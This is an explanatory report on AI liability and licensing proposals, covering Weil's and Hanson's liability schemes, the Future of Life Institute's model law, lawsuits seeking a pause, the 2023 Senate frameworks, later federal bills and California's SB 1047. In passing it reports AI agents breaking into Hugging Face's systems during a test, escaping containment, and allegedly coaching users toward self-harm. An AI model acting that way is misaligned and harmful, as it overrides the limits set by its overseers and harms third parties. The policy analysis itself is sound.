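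That last step would put Aguirre in conflict with Weil, whose savings clause is meant to stop companies from escaping lawsuits by following the rules. Suppose a licensed model passed every required test and then caused $3 billion of damage through a fault nobody had thought to test for. The developer would have to pay under Weil's plan, but under Aguirre's final arrangement it would pay only if it had been negligent, and the licence would help it argue that it had not. Aguirre can accept this because he expects the licensing agency to keep the most dangerous systems from being built, whereas Weil doubts that any agency knows how to make such systems safe.

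### The Future of Life Institute's model law

In July 2026 the institute proposed a liability law of its own. The summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes strict liability for developers whose general-purpose models cause catastrophic harm. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the limit Aguirre proposed. Harm counts as catastrophic if it includes any of the following:

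- at least 100 deaths;
- at least 500 serious injuries;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

Victims could sue individually or as a class, and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties. If several frontier developers worked on a model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. A company that published a model for download would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller businesses that use their models. The law would preserve existing claims, so victims of smaller accidents could still sue for negligence.

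Like Weil, the institute compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals. But Weil's extra damages apply to accidents small enough for a developer to compensate, while the institute's model law applies strict liability only to very large harms, when a developer is least likely to be able to pay. Under that law, the company in the opening example, with $10 billion of assets, would still skip the safety work and release the model. The institute's summary describes the possible harm as more than any insurer could absorb, but it mentions neither compulsory insurance nor extra damages for near misses.

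The law would give developers a stronger incentive to prevent disasters that cost a few billion dollars, which the richest of them could pay for. It also adds up harm over any 12-month period, so many smaller injuries could together reach the threshold. If courts found that a chatbot had caused 100 suicides in a year, its developer could be strictly liable for all of them. The incident at Hugging Face revealed a great deal about whether developers can control their systems, but OpenAI's agents probably did far too little damage there to trigger strict liability. Unless a court counted the platform as critical infrastructure, the incident would stay under ordinary negligence law.

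### Which restraint is easier to enforce

Defenders of liability can reply that a pause has the same international problem. Aguirre accepts that developers can usually avoid a local ban by moving, and he thinks a ban on superintelligence would need at least China and the United States to decide independently not to build it. In the racing example, a lab under a national pause would have no chance of winning the prize while its foreign rival kept working. Under national liability, the lab could continue more slowly and might still finish first. A pause in only one country is therefore likely to reduce its labs' lead more than liability would.

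Weil told Filan that liability would be much easier to achieve than a global ban. This is true of liability in the United States, where courts already hear such claims and several of the leading developers are based. But a national liability law wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's condition, and worldwide liability would lose much of its advantage over a ban because it would also need a treaty. National liability could still influence some foreign labs, since those that sell models to American businesses would risk losing that income if they ignored American court judgments. Labs with no American sales would have little to lose.

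Aguirre's case for enforcing a ban relies on inspectors having an easier job than judges. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which inspectors can count without having to work out what caused an accident or how likely a catastrophe was. He admits this advantage may not last. As chips improve, a dangerous amount of computation will fit into smaller clusters, so the rules would affect more owners. Better algorithms could also make smaller training runs dangerous, and the limit on computation would then have to fall.

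Labs might instead agree among themselves to slow down. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that some chief executives have supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. But such an agreement might break competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Liability avoids this legal risk because each company responds to its own expected damages without having to talk to its rivals.

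A pause also needs a rule for when it ends. The 2023 signatories wanted labs and outside experts to use the six months to write safety protocols, but nobody could be sure that six months would be enough. Under liability, a developer can proceed as soon as it is willing to bear the cost, without waiting for officials to agree that the danger has passed. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the developer's estimate of the danger.

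One supporter of Hanson's plan said in an online discussion that governments should directly prevent owners from monitoring their AI systems negligently, if that were possible. The supporter favoured liability because they doubted that governments could do it.

Another participant claimed that Hanson wants AI to replace humans and that readers should treat anything he argues about AI as an attempt to hasten this. The accusation might be a reason to check his factual claims carefully, such as his expectation that near misses will be much more common than catastrophes. But people can test that claim against the record of incidents, and calculate the penalties under his formula, without knowing his motives. If they suspect him of wanting weak penalties, they can choose higher values for *M* and *F*. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Hanson about AI as strongly as anyone, judged the plan by the effects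 it would have.

### Asking a California court for a pause

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business, asking a San Francisco court to impose something close to a pause. Their lawyers include a member of LASST, which had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in September.

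The California nonprofits want the judge to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of the suit, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want the judge to stop the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the non-profits call unlawful:

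- having AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers might be unable to contain.

The non-profits also call the companies' conduct a *public nuisance*, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains as harm to public health and enjoyment. They cite past incidents and the danger of worse ones. Swenson reports that they say the companies have already harmed them, because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. LASST made a similar argument in September.

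Much of the evidence from the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs consists of warnings by the companies' own leaders. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes very badly. Such statements make it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't have foreseen a disaster. But if the suit succeeded because of these statements, executives elsewhere would have a reason not to voice their fears, much as Ramakrishnan expects companies to avoid tests that might reveal dangers.

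A court order would avoid the main weaknesses of damages. It could take effect before anyone died, it would bind a company that thought its system was safe, and it would work even if the company couldn't pay damages. But it would give up the main advantage of strict liability, that a court only has to measure harm that has already happened. The judge would have to decide that the danger from models that don't yet exist outweighs their benefits. Enforcing the order would also require a way to tell whether a new model was more capable than an old one, when it might be better at some tasks and worse at others.

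The order would also bind only the companies in the suit. It would freeze each at its own level, so the leader would stay ahead of the other four, but any lab the non-profits hadn't sued could overtake all five. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, freezing five companies would have the same flaw as imposing liability in one country.

The day after the non-profits sued, Hetzscholdt (2026) wrote in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that their evidence of safety problems was much stronger than their case for the particular order they sought. Hetzscholdt pointed out that nobody can predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and that governments allow them because companies can manage the risks. The dispute then becomes whether AI developers can manage theirs, and the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that OpenAI could not. In September,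 lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already urged caution about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

Public officials have asked courts for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case against OpenAI to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, which would be a kind of licensing by court order. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. A company could in principle meet either condition and continue developing models, whereas the non-profits want the freeze to apply however safe a new model appears.

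Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. In the non-profits' case, Bot Mutiny found no ruling by 13 November, and none of the companies had filed a response.

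## Liability beside licensing in the 2023 Senate frameworks and the federal bills that followed

Hanson and McCluskey proposed liability as an alternative to a pause, and Weil proposed it as a better main policy tool than regulation. The senators who did most to promote licensing in 2023 wanted liability as well, so that victims could sue licensed developers. Most later federal proposals have included either licensing or liability, but not both. None had become law by early December 2026.

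### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published a short outline for a future bill. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law at the time. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, includes the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

The senators wanted an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality and use of its data, and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would make the body harder for the industry to capture.

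The same companies would be liable when their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court recognises. The oversight body could take action against them, and victims could sue. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted Congress to prohibit some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent.

They didn't say whether liability should be strict or based on negligence. They included no compulsory insurance and no extra damages for near misses, so only the licence addressed the judgment-proof problem. They also offered licensed developers no protection from suits, so liability supplemented licensing, as van der Merwe and colleagues would recommend the following year.

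Licensing and liability would each have covered some cases that the other missed. When an OpenAI agent reached the live internet in September 2026, nobody suffered a loss worth suing over, but a licensed developer might have had to report the incident. If a licensed model hurt people through a fault that no test had looked for, they could have sued. The oversight body would also have published significant incidents in a database, which might have helped victims discover that an AI system was involved. Ramakrishnan fears that under liability alone, developers would skip tests to avoid creating incriminating records. A licensed developer could not have done this, because testing was a condition of the licence.

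Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) summarises the senators' hearing on the framework on 12 September. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the framework a "strong and positive" step. Bill Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, agreed that companies should not release models before they were safe, but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog called audits, assessments and certifications "half-measures" when lawmakers relied on them alone, arguing that they distract from whether a particular system should exist.

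Hartzog's objection resembles the economists' complaint that negligence liability makes companies take care but doesn't make them ask whether the activity is worth its remaining risk. A licence that depends only on having the right safety programmes has the same gap. Strict liability would help fill it, at least for companies that could pay damages, but the senators put off deciding whether to impose it.

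Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. AGORA lists the framework as a proposal that Congress has not enacted.

### The bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity

In their plan for legal accountability, Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted Congress to rule out Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act as a possible defence for AI companies. Section 230 protects online services from most suits over content that other people provide. If someone posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can sue the writer but generally not the network. A company has no such protection for content that it helped to develop.

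A chatbot's answers are hard to classify as either the developer's content or someone else's. The developer's model composes them, but in response to a user's request and after training on text that other people wrote. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared generative AI to a search engine and wanted Congress to amend Section 230, partly because he feared that liability would discourage innovation. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, which later became the Institute for Law & AI, thought the most sensible reading was that generative AI creates content and so falls outside Section 230's immunity. No court had settled the question by the end of 2023.

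On 14 June 2023, before they published their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 immunity in civil claims and criminal prosecutions involving generative AI. Senator Hawley's office (2023), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, gave deepfakes as the main example of the harm they had in mind. Blumenthal called the bill a first step towards a wider set of rules.

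The bill would have removed a defence without making the rest of a case easier to prove. In an invented example, a chatbot falsely tells patients that a surgeon has killed someone, and the surgeon loses $2 million of income. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a court applies Section 230, and the surgeon would otherwise have an even chance of winning, the developer's expected damages are $700,000. Without the immunity, they are $1 million. A developer might also invoke Section 230 if its model had explained to a criminal how to make a pathogen. The defence looks much weaker when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, because the hospital is complaining about what the agent did, not about anything it published.

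On 13 December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, as the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reports. The bill went no further that year.

Opposition had come from both left and right. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the industry group Chamber of Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity among the signatories of a letter to Senate leaders. The signatories argued in the letter, R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter December 11 2023* (2023), that the courts should have time to work out how Section 230 applied and that the bill's wording was too broad.

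They had a point about the wording. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would have removed protection whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". That wording could plausibly cover a social network that merely hosted an image a user had altered with AI, so someone could want developers to be liable for their own chatbots and still vote against the bill.

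### Schumer's framework and the liability forum

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, included accountability among the five aims of his separate SAFE Innovation Framework of June 2023. According to LexBlog's summary, he wanted to impose liability on people or groups who violated guardrails by promoting misinformation, engaging in bias or infringing intellectual property. Liability of this kind depends on breaking a rule, so a developer that followed every rule and still caused a disaster might owe nothing. Blumenthal and Hawley's plan was broader because it covered any harm that a court would recognise.

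Schumer doubted that ordinary committee hearings could keep up with AI, so he and three colleagues held nine private meetings, called AI Insight Forums. The sixth, on 8 November 2023, covered privacy in its first hour and liability in its second. Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that participants spent much of the second hour on Section 230, and that many of them thought it should not protect generative AI.

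The senators also wanted to know whether liability should be strict or based on negligence, and which company should bear it when one supplies the training data, another builds the model and a third sells an application. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that most people agreed it should fall on whoever was best placed to take reasonable steps to avoid the harm. This principle is sensible but doesn't settle the hardest cases, such as when a criminal removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. The developer may have been the only company able to prevent the crime, and could have done so only by not publishing the model.

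Schumer and Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, both treated liability and regulation as compatible. Lewis thought existing law could handle some claims, such as copyright claims, but wanted an expert regulator that could keep pace with the technology. After the meeting, Schumer spoke of "the need for a clear duty of care" (Common Dreams, 2024) and wanted a standards body to play a major part.

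Arnold gave the senators the most detailed plan for combining liability with licensing. In the written statement *AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers would also be strictly liable when a model copied itself to other computers, altered itself or pursued goals of its own. These conditions overlap with several on the list Hanson used to multiply damages, but Arnold used them to decide when liability should be strict.

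Arnold proposed timing a developer's duties according to the kind of harm. If people can contain and repair the damage, the law should encourage companies to detect it quickly. If they can't, as with an uncontrolled AI system or a collapse of the financial system, the law should impose stronger duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities, before anything goes wrong. An agency would update those duties as methods improved. Arnold thus accepted the main objection to liability-first proposals, that damages are least useful for the worst harms, but kept damages for the rest.

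In the statement, Arnold also warned that if a law made developers liable when criminals stole a model, but not when they published the model for anyone to download, they could avoid liability by publishing. Arnold suggested making developers, perhaps only the largest ones, strictly liable in both cases, or letting them apply for protection if they met certain conditions. Arnold also asked Congress to include a savings clause in any federal AI law, so that the law would not displace state tort claims.

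The Senate discussed human extinction at a different meeting. On 6 December Schumer asked the participants in the eighth forum, among them Bengio, Russell and Bourgon, to estimate the probability of doom. Bourgon gave a double-digit figure. Miller lists regulatory bodies and risk thresholds among the topics of that meeting, but not liability, and the list for the liability forum doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The senators therefore heard about lawsuits mostly from people concerned with privacy, consumer protection and innovation, though Arnold was an exception.

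In 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published their conclusions as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They wrote that existing laws, including those on consumer protection and civil rights, needed to apply "consistently and effectively" to AI systems and their developers, and asked Senate committees to find gaps and draft language to fill them. They also supported spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research. They went considerably less far on licensing than the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, and left the committees to decide who should pay for harm.

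### The Center for AI Policy's support for both

Safety groups that responded to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework generally wanted more of both liability and licensing. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, noted that its executive director had already told Congress that a new agency might need to license AI software. CSET was also exploring how tort liability could make companies put people's welfare ahead of profit.

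The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that campaigned for federal safety laws, expected that AI could pose catastrophic risks within three to ten years. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the group supported licences for advanced general-purpose models and asked that the oversight body examine whether each model could write malicious software, help to design biological weapons, copy itself or deceive people. Models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for forecasting demand or detecting fraud, would get a quick exemption.

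The group also wanted three changes to liability law. Victims should be able to collect full damages from a developer when the criminal who misused its model has no money. Congress should state that developers of advanced AI owe the public a duty of care, because most states weigh many factors to decide whether such a duty exists, which makes the outcome hard to predict. Developers should be strictly liable when their models cause more than $100 million of physical injury, death or property damage.

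It gave two reasons for strict liability above that amount: AI changes so fast that any detailed standard of care would be out of date within a few years, and a developer whose system did so much damage had probably been careless. The second reason is weaker, because a careful company can also cause that much damage by accident. If the size of the damage is only evidence of carelessness, the law could presume negligence and let the company try to disprove it. The first reason is better, but licence conditions would go out of date too. To deal with that, the group proposed letting the oversight body adjust its thresholds as the technology changed.

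In the opening example, suppose the oversight body makes the $300 million of safety work a condition of the licence. A developer that can pay for all $100 billion of possible damage would also expect to pay $200 million in damages. Its total cost would be $500 million, so it would hold back a model that earns $400 million. A developer with only $10 billion would expect to pay just $20 million in damages, for a total cost of $320 million, so it would release the model. The licence makes both developers do the safety work, but strict liability stops only the richer one from releasing a model that does more harm than good. To stop the other, an official would have to refuse the licence.

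The $100 million threshold is a tenth of the property damage that would trigger the Future of Life Institute's model law of 2026, so many more accidents would meet it. But both plans leave small near misses, which Hanson and Weil most want to charge for, to negligence law. This gap was a smaller problem for the Center for AI Policy than for Hanson and Weil, because the Center was relying on the licence to prevent catastrophes.

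It also cited a poll in which 73 per cent of voters thought AI companies should be liable for harm from the technologies they create, and 11 per cent disagreed. That is strong support for liability in general, but it doesn't show whether voters think a careful company should have to pay.

### The two halves return as separate bills

In 2025 Hawley returned to both parts of the framework in separate bills. On 29 September he and Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S.2937), which would apply products liability to AI systems. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), people could sue developers in federal court over a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken promise about the product. The bill would also provide for strict liability.

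Such a law would settle the old question of whether software counts as a product. It might also let victims of an accident that bankrupts a small developer seek damages from the larger business that used its system. A company that merely deploys someone else's system could ask a court to dismiss it from the case, but only if the developer was available and solvent.

Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says some claims would require showing that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design, although the bill also provides another route. The alternative-design test works better for a chatbot that lacked an obvious safeguard than for a very capable system that nobody knows how to make safe, as Weil pointed out about existing law.

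The other bill, which Blumenthal co-sponsored, would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and evaluate the risk of incidents such as a loss of control or an enemy turning a system into a weapon. The two bills could work together, but Congress could pass one without the other, which would have been harder with a single bill based on the 2023 framework. In late September 2026 Blumenthal was still urging other senators to support the testing bill.

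Drafts by other members in 2026 combined the two instruments in different ways. In March the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and the businesses that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm, and make them liable if they didn't. It would override some state rules on AI, but its savings clause may leave room for general state laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The bill would also end Section 230, for social networks as well as chatbots, and require outside audits to detect political discrimination, PYMNTS reports. The audit requirement is an ex ante rule, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

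The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, relied more on regulation. Samp, Tobey and colleagues explain in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that frontier developers would have to report to the government and submit to outside audits, and could owe civil penalties if they didn't comply. These penalties can apply before any harm occurs, and they don't compensate victims.

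In return, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. This matters for liability because American tort law is mostly state law. Depending on its wording, a federal statute can displace only a state's safety rules or ordinary lawsuits as well. Arnold had asked for a savings clause in 2023 to preserve those lawsuits.

At least one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some companies and members of Congress also opposed it, and many observers expected it to fail, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

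### A duty of care without a victim

By September 2026 the most important talks were in the Senate, where Cruz, who had blocked Hawley's liability bill in 2023, was negotiating with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill for the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

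Schumer and the Center for AI Policy had also asked for a duty of care, but the center wanted one that injured people could enforce by suing. The 2026 negotiators were considering a duty that officials would enforce. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

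Suppose a developer skips an important containment test and nothing goes wrong. Nobody can sue, but the commerce secretary could still demand the results and act if the company had none. The version with officials in charge is therefore much better suited to a catastrophe that leaves no one to bring a claim. If the system instead does $2 billion of damage, the victims will need a right to sue. Under ordinary tort law, they could cite the skipped test as evidence of negligence. But the negotiators also planned to override state AI laws, and a broad enough override could eliminate that claim.

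The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear how much state law would remain in force. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the talks covered biological and nuclear threats and that the committee might consider a bill.

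A power to block releases differs from the licensing Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. A licence requires a company to wait for government approval, whereas under the terms Stan describes, a company could apparently go ahead unless officials intervened. The government would need to find out about the danger and act in time.

### Liability for AI agents that hack

Hawley made liability central to the discussion again after companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 30 September he chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on these attacks, where he said that if a company recklessly made an AI product that shut down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) contrasts this with the position of President Trump, who opposed new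 regulation because of competition with China. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding".

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced their bill the next day. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley had said beforehand that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

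Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence, because the victim must show that the company knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Suppose an AI agent's break-in costs a hospital $50 million, and the hospital has a 60 per cent chance of proving negligence but only a 20 per cent chance of proving recklessness. The developer would expect to pay $30 million under a negligence standard and $10 million under a recklessness standard. A new recklessness claim does no harm and may help if the hospital can still sue for negligence under state law, but the hospital is worse off if the new claim replaces that right.

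A recklessness standard also strengthens the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan, because a developer that never tests whether its agents will break out of containment has less to fear from a rule that depends on what it knew. Hugging Face might do better than most victims under such a rule, because LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters meant to block high-risk hacking, which sounds like a deliberate choice.

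Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged the senators to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. He thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already support some claims. He was less confident about criminal law, because some hacking offences require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human hackers in mind. Hawley said his bill would make clear that the criminal penalties applied to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

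Several of the other witnesses came from AI safety organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked for mandatory evaluations of models that companies are still developing or using internally. This rule would have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hobbhahn also wanted companies to preserve their agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Investigators could use these records to understand an incident, and victims could use them in court.

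The Democrats on the panel mostly talked about mandatory standards and reviews, while most of Hawley's fellow Republicans warned against falling behind China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend, but the company said it wanted to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

On 7 October, Trahan proposed her own liability law, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), which is a discussion draft, according to the announcement in Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

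Tort law matters most for third parties. A business that buys an AI agent can negotiate over who pays if something goes wrong, or choose another supplier, but a hospital that the agent attacks has no contract with the developer and no say in the agent's design.

Trahan had helped write the Great American AI Act four months earlier, so she evidently didn't think audits and penalties made lawsuits unnecessary. But like Hawley, she put regulation and liability in separate documents. On the day she released the CLAIM Act, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published another framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

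### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess frontier developers and their models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), developers could pay the evaluators, provided this didn't compromise the evaluators' independence. Weil had objected to a similar arrangement for independent verification organisations.

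The government could stop a release only if the model might cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release, and no other agency could suspend the model.

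In the Senate talks, by contrast, the government would make the decision and the company would have to challenge it. The difference matters most when experts disagree. A licensing official can refuse permission without deciding who is right if even the lowest estimate of expected harm exceeds the model's value. Under Anthropic's draft, the company's lawyers could use the same disagreement to argue that the government had not proved its case. A judge would also have to assess a risk before any harm had occurred, which is one of the things van der Merwe and colleagues doubt courts are equipped to do.

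The terms that TechSpot reports cover only testing and blocking models, not compensation for victims. Safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than legislation already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that part of the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the new wording preserves state tort claims, the federal power to block models would add to them. Otherwise, victims could lose their right to sue in exchange for a power that the government might rarely be able to use.

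## California's SB 1047: what its liability provisions said and how they changed

California's SB 1047 would have set safety rules for AI developers and let the state sue them. In 2024, Anthropic argued about how far the bill should let officials act against a developer whose model had hurt no one. The company wanted fewer rules and more reliance on liability, and legislators gave it much of what it asked for before the governor vetoed the bill.

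Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, which in California means that they promoted it from outside the legislature. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, the last from early September.

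### Which models and harms the bill covered

The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024, however little it cost. As training became cheaper, this second test would have brought in more and more small companies. The legislature dropped it, and under the final version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), the computing power used to train a model also had to cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the threshold for operations but not the $100 million threshold.

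A company that adapted someone else's covered model could become a developer itself if it spent more than $10 million on computing power. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper adaptations, as the AI safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*. This responsibility mattered most for models that anyone could download, because a criminal can usually remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million.

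The final bill aimed to prevent *critical harm*, which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious enough crime;
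- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define mass casualties. It counted a harm only if the model caused it or *materially enabled* it, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, writes that harm would still count if, for example, a model combined obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon.

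A large developer could pay for $500 million of damage, but nobody could compensate all the victims of an engineered pandemic. For the worst harms it listed, the bill therefore relied on the precautions developers had to take in advance.

### What developers had to do

SB 1047 required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut down every copy under their control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. Developers could choose the details, but they had to follow their own protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, and publish a version without trade secrets or dangerous information.

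Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. From 2026, it would have to hire an independent auditor every year. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Incidents included a critical failure of the developer's controls that increased the risk of critical harm.

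The bill required both tests and records, which addressed part of Ramakrishnan's objection to liability. But it let developers design their own tests, and a developer that feared lawsuits could still have designed weak ones.

The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. This went further than ordinary negligence law, because a court could have decided that a model was too dangerous to release even if its developer had taken every known precaution. The prohibition did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, so it would not have stopped a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though the duties to secure the model and report incidents would still have applied.

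### Who could sue, and whether the liability was new

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. The bill gave injured people no private right of action. The one exception for individuals was that workers who suffered retaliation for reporting dangers could ask a court for a temporary order.

The attorney general could seek fines, an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), damages and punitive damages. Under the February version, a court could award damages to "persons aggrieved", but only if the attorney general sued. The final version allowed damages without specifying who would receive them. It also kept California's usual requirement of oppression, fraud or malice for punitive damages, so it left in place the obstacle that Weil most wants legislatures to remove.

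Two provisions made liability harder to escape. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability to customers. If a group of companies had unreasonably arranged its structure to avoid liability, a court could make the affiliated companies pay. This second provision is close to one of Shavell's remedies for the judgment-proof problem.

Commentators often described SB 1047 as a liability bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, wrote that it would impose "a form of liability" on developers. But California developers already had a duty to be careful. In its analysis of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that state law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The final bill used the same standard and did not make developers strictly liable.

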